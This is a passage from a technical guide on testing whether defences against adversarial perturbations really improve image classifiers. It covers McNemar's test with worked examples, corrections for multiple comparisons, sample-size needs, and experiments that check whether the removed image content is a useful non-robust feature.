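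| D − B, ordinary attack | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Positive | Near zero | Near zero | Sign varies |
| D − B, shuffled perturbation | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | No gain | – | Near zero | Sign varies |
| D − B, attack with random labels | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | No gain; predictions match the random labels | Near zero | Near zero | Sign varies |
| Adaptive or transferred attack | – | – | – | D falls sharply | – | – |
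| D for a model trained on shuffled labels | Chance level | Chance level | Above chance | Chance level | Chance level | Chance level |
| Errors corrected on clean images | More than control filter | More than control filter | – | – | Same as control filter | Difference varies |
| Labels predicted from the removed content | Chance level | Above chance | – | – | – | – |

The first two columns assume that the removal corrects more errors than it introduces. Otherwise B won't exceed A.

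Several explanations can be true at once. A defence might correct a few ordinary errors while the attack adds label information to many more images, so the evaluator should estimate how much each contributes.

### Testing whether a gain is due to chance

McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same images and uses only the images on which one is right and the other wrong. If a defence has no overall effect, a changed prediction is equally likely to go either way. With c corrected and b broken images, the simplest version of the statistic, given in Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025), is

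$$\chi^2 = \frac{(c-b)^2}{c+b}$$

By chance alone, this exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|c-b|-1)^2}{c+b}$$

The table shows the results of both versions for the earlier example of 1,000 images, with 30 corrected and 12 broken, and for one with a smaller gain. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the defence has no overall effect.

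| Corrected | Broken | Net gain | Simple statistic | Dietterich's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 1.8 points | 7.7 (p ≈ 0.0055) | 6.9 (p ≈ 0.009) |
| 15 | 12 | 0.3 points | 0.3 (p ≈ 0.56) | 0.1 (p ≈ 0.70) |

The first result is unlikely to be chance, while the second is no evidence of a gain. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares methods of detecting AI use, replaces these approximations with an exact binomial calculation when fewer than 25 predictions change.

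A common alternative compares the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples. Dietterich points out that accuracies measured on the same test set aren't independent, and in the 30-to-12 example this method would miss the gain.

Dietterich compared five statistical tests and found that, for learning algorithms that researchers can run only once, only McNemar's test had an acceptable rate of false alarms. But the test doesn't measure how much the result would vary with different training data or random starting weights. This limitation matters little when a fixed filter is placed in front of a fixed classifier and the claim concerns only that classifier. Testing a claim about adversarial training in general requires several trained networks of each kind.

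Testing many filters or datasets also raises the risk of a false positive. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), which compares methods for spotting distorted thinking in text, ran three McNemar tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three. By the same rule, the 30-to-12 result would be significant as one of three comparisons but not as one of ten, where the threshold is 0.005.

A statistically significant effect can also be small. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 738 photographs left the jammed group after a 2% crop and 873 entered it. McNemar's test, which works for any yes-or-no property, gives a simple statistic of about 11.3 and a p-value of about 0.0008. The group's growth is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only 135 of the 50,000 photographs.

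Detecting small effects requires large test sets. If a defence changes whether the prediction is right on 10% of images and raises accuracy by half a percentage point, an evaluator needs about 31,000 images for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the measured gain, B − A, would be about one percentage point, twice the gain itself.

### Is the removed pattern a non-robust feature?

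If the defence passes these tests, the evaluator still has to show that what it removed was both useful and non-robust. For a simple filter T, the removed content of an image x is

$$r(x) = x - T(x)$$

The evaluator computes r(x) for natural training images, trains a new classifier on these outputs with the images' true labels, and tests it on r(x) from fresh natural images. Accuracy above chance shows that the removed content is useful. Accuracy at chance suggests that it is noise, although a different classifier might find a pattern that this one missed.

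The content a filter removes can be both useful and robust. For example, a filter that keeps only coarse structure also removes the sharp outlines of objects, which a small perturbation may not be able to hide. With two classes, a linear filter and a linear classifier, the evaluator can check whether the removed content is robust using the earlier formula for linear features, ρ − ε·Σ|vᵢ|. Here ρ is the correlation of the classifier's score with the label on fresh images, and the vᵢ are the score's weights on the original pixel values. If ρ is 0.2 and Σ|vᵢ| is 20, a budget ε of 4/255 reduces the correlation to about −0.11, so the feature is non-robust at that budget.

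For neural networks, the evaluator can repeat the fixed-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, but train the new network only on what the defence removes from the perturbed images. If that network can predict the true labels of fresh, unmodified images from what the defence removes from them, the defence removes at least one useful non-robust feature.

The final step is to test whether the feature caused the errors that the defence corrected. For example, if fine detail made the original classifier mistake a wolf for a husky, and the defence corrected this, then a separate classifier trained only on the removed detail of other photographs should tend to predict "husky" for this one. Its predictions should match the original wrong answers more often on errors that the defence corrected than on errors that only the control filter corrected. If they match equally often in both groups, the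 evaluator has found a useful non-robust feature but no evidence that removing it corrected the errors.
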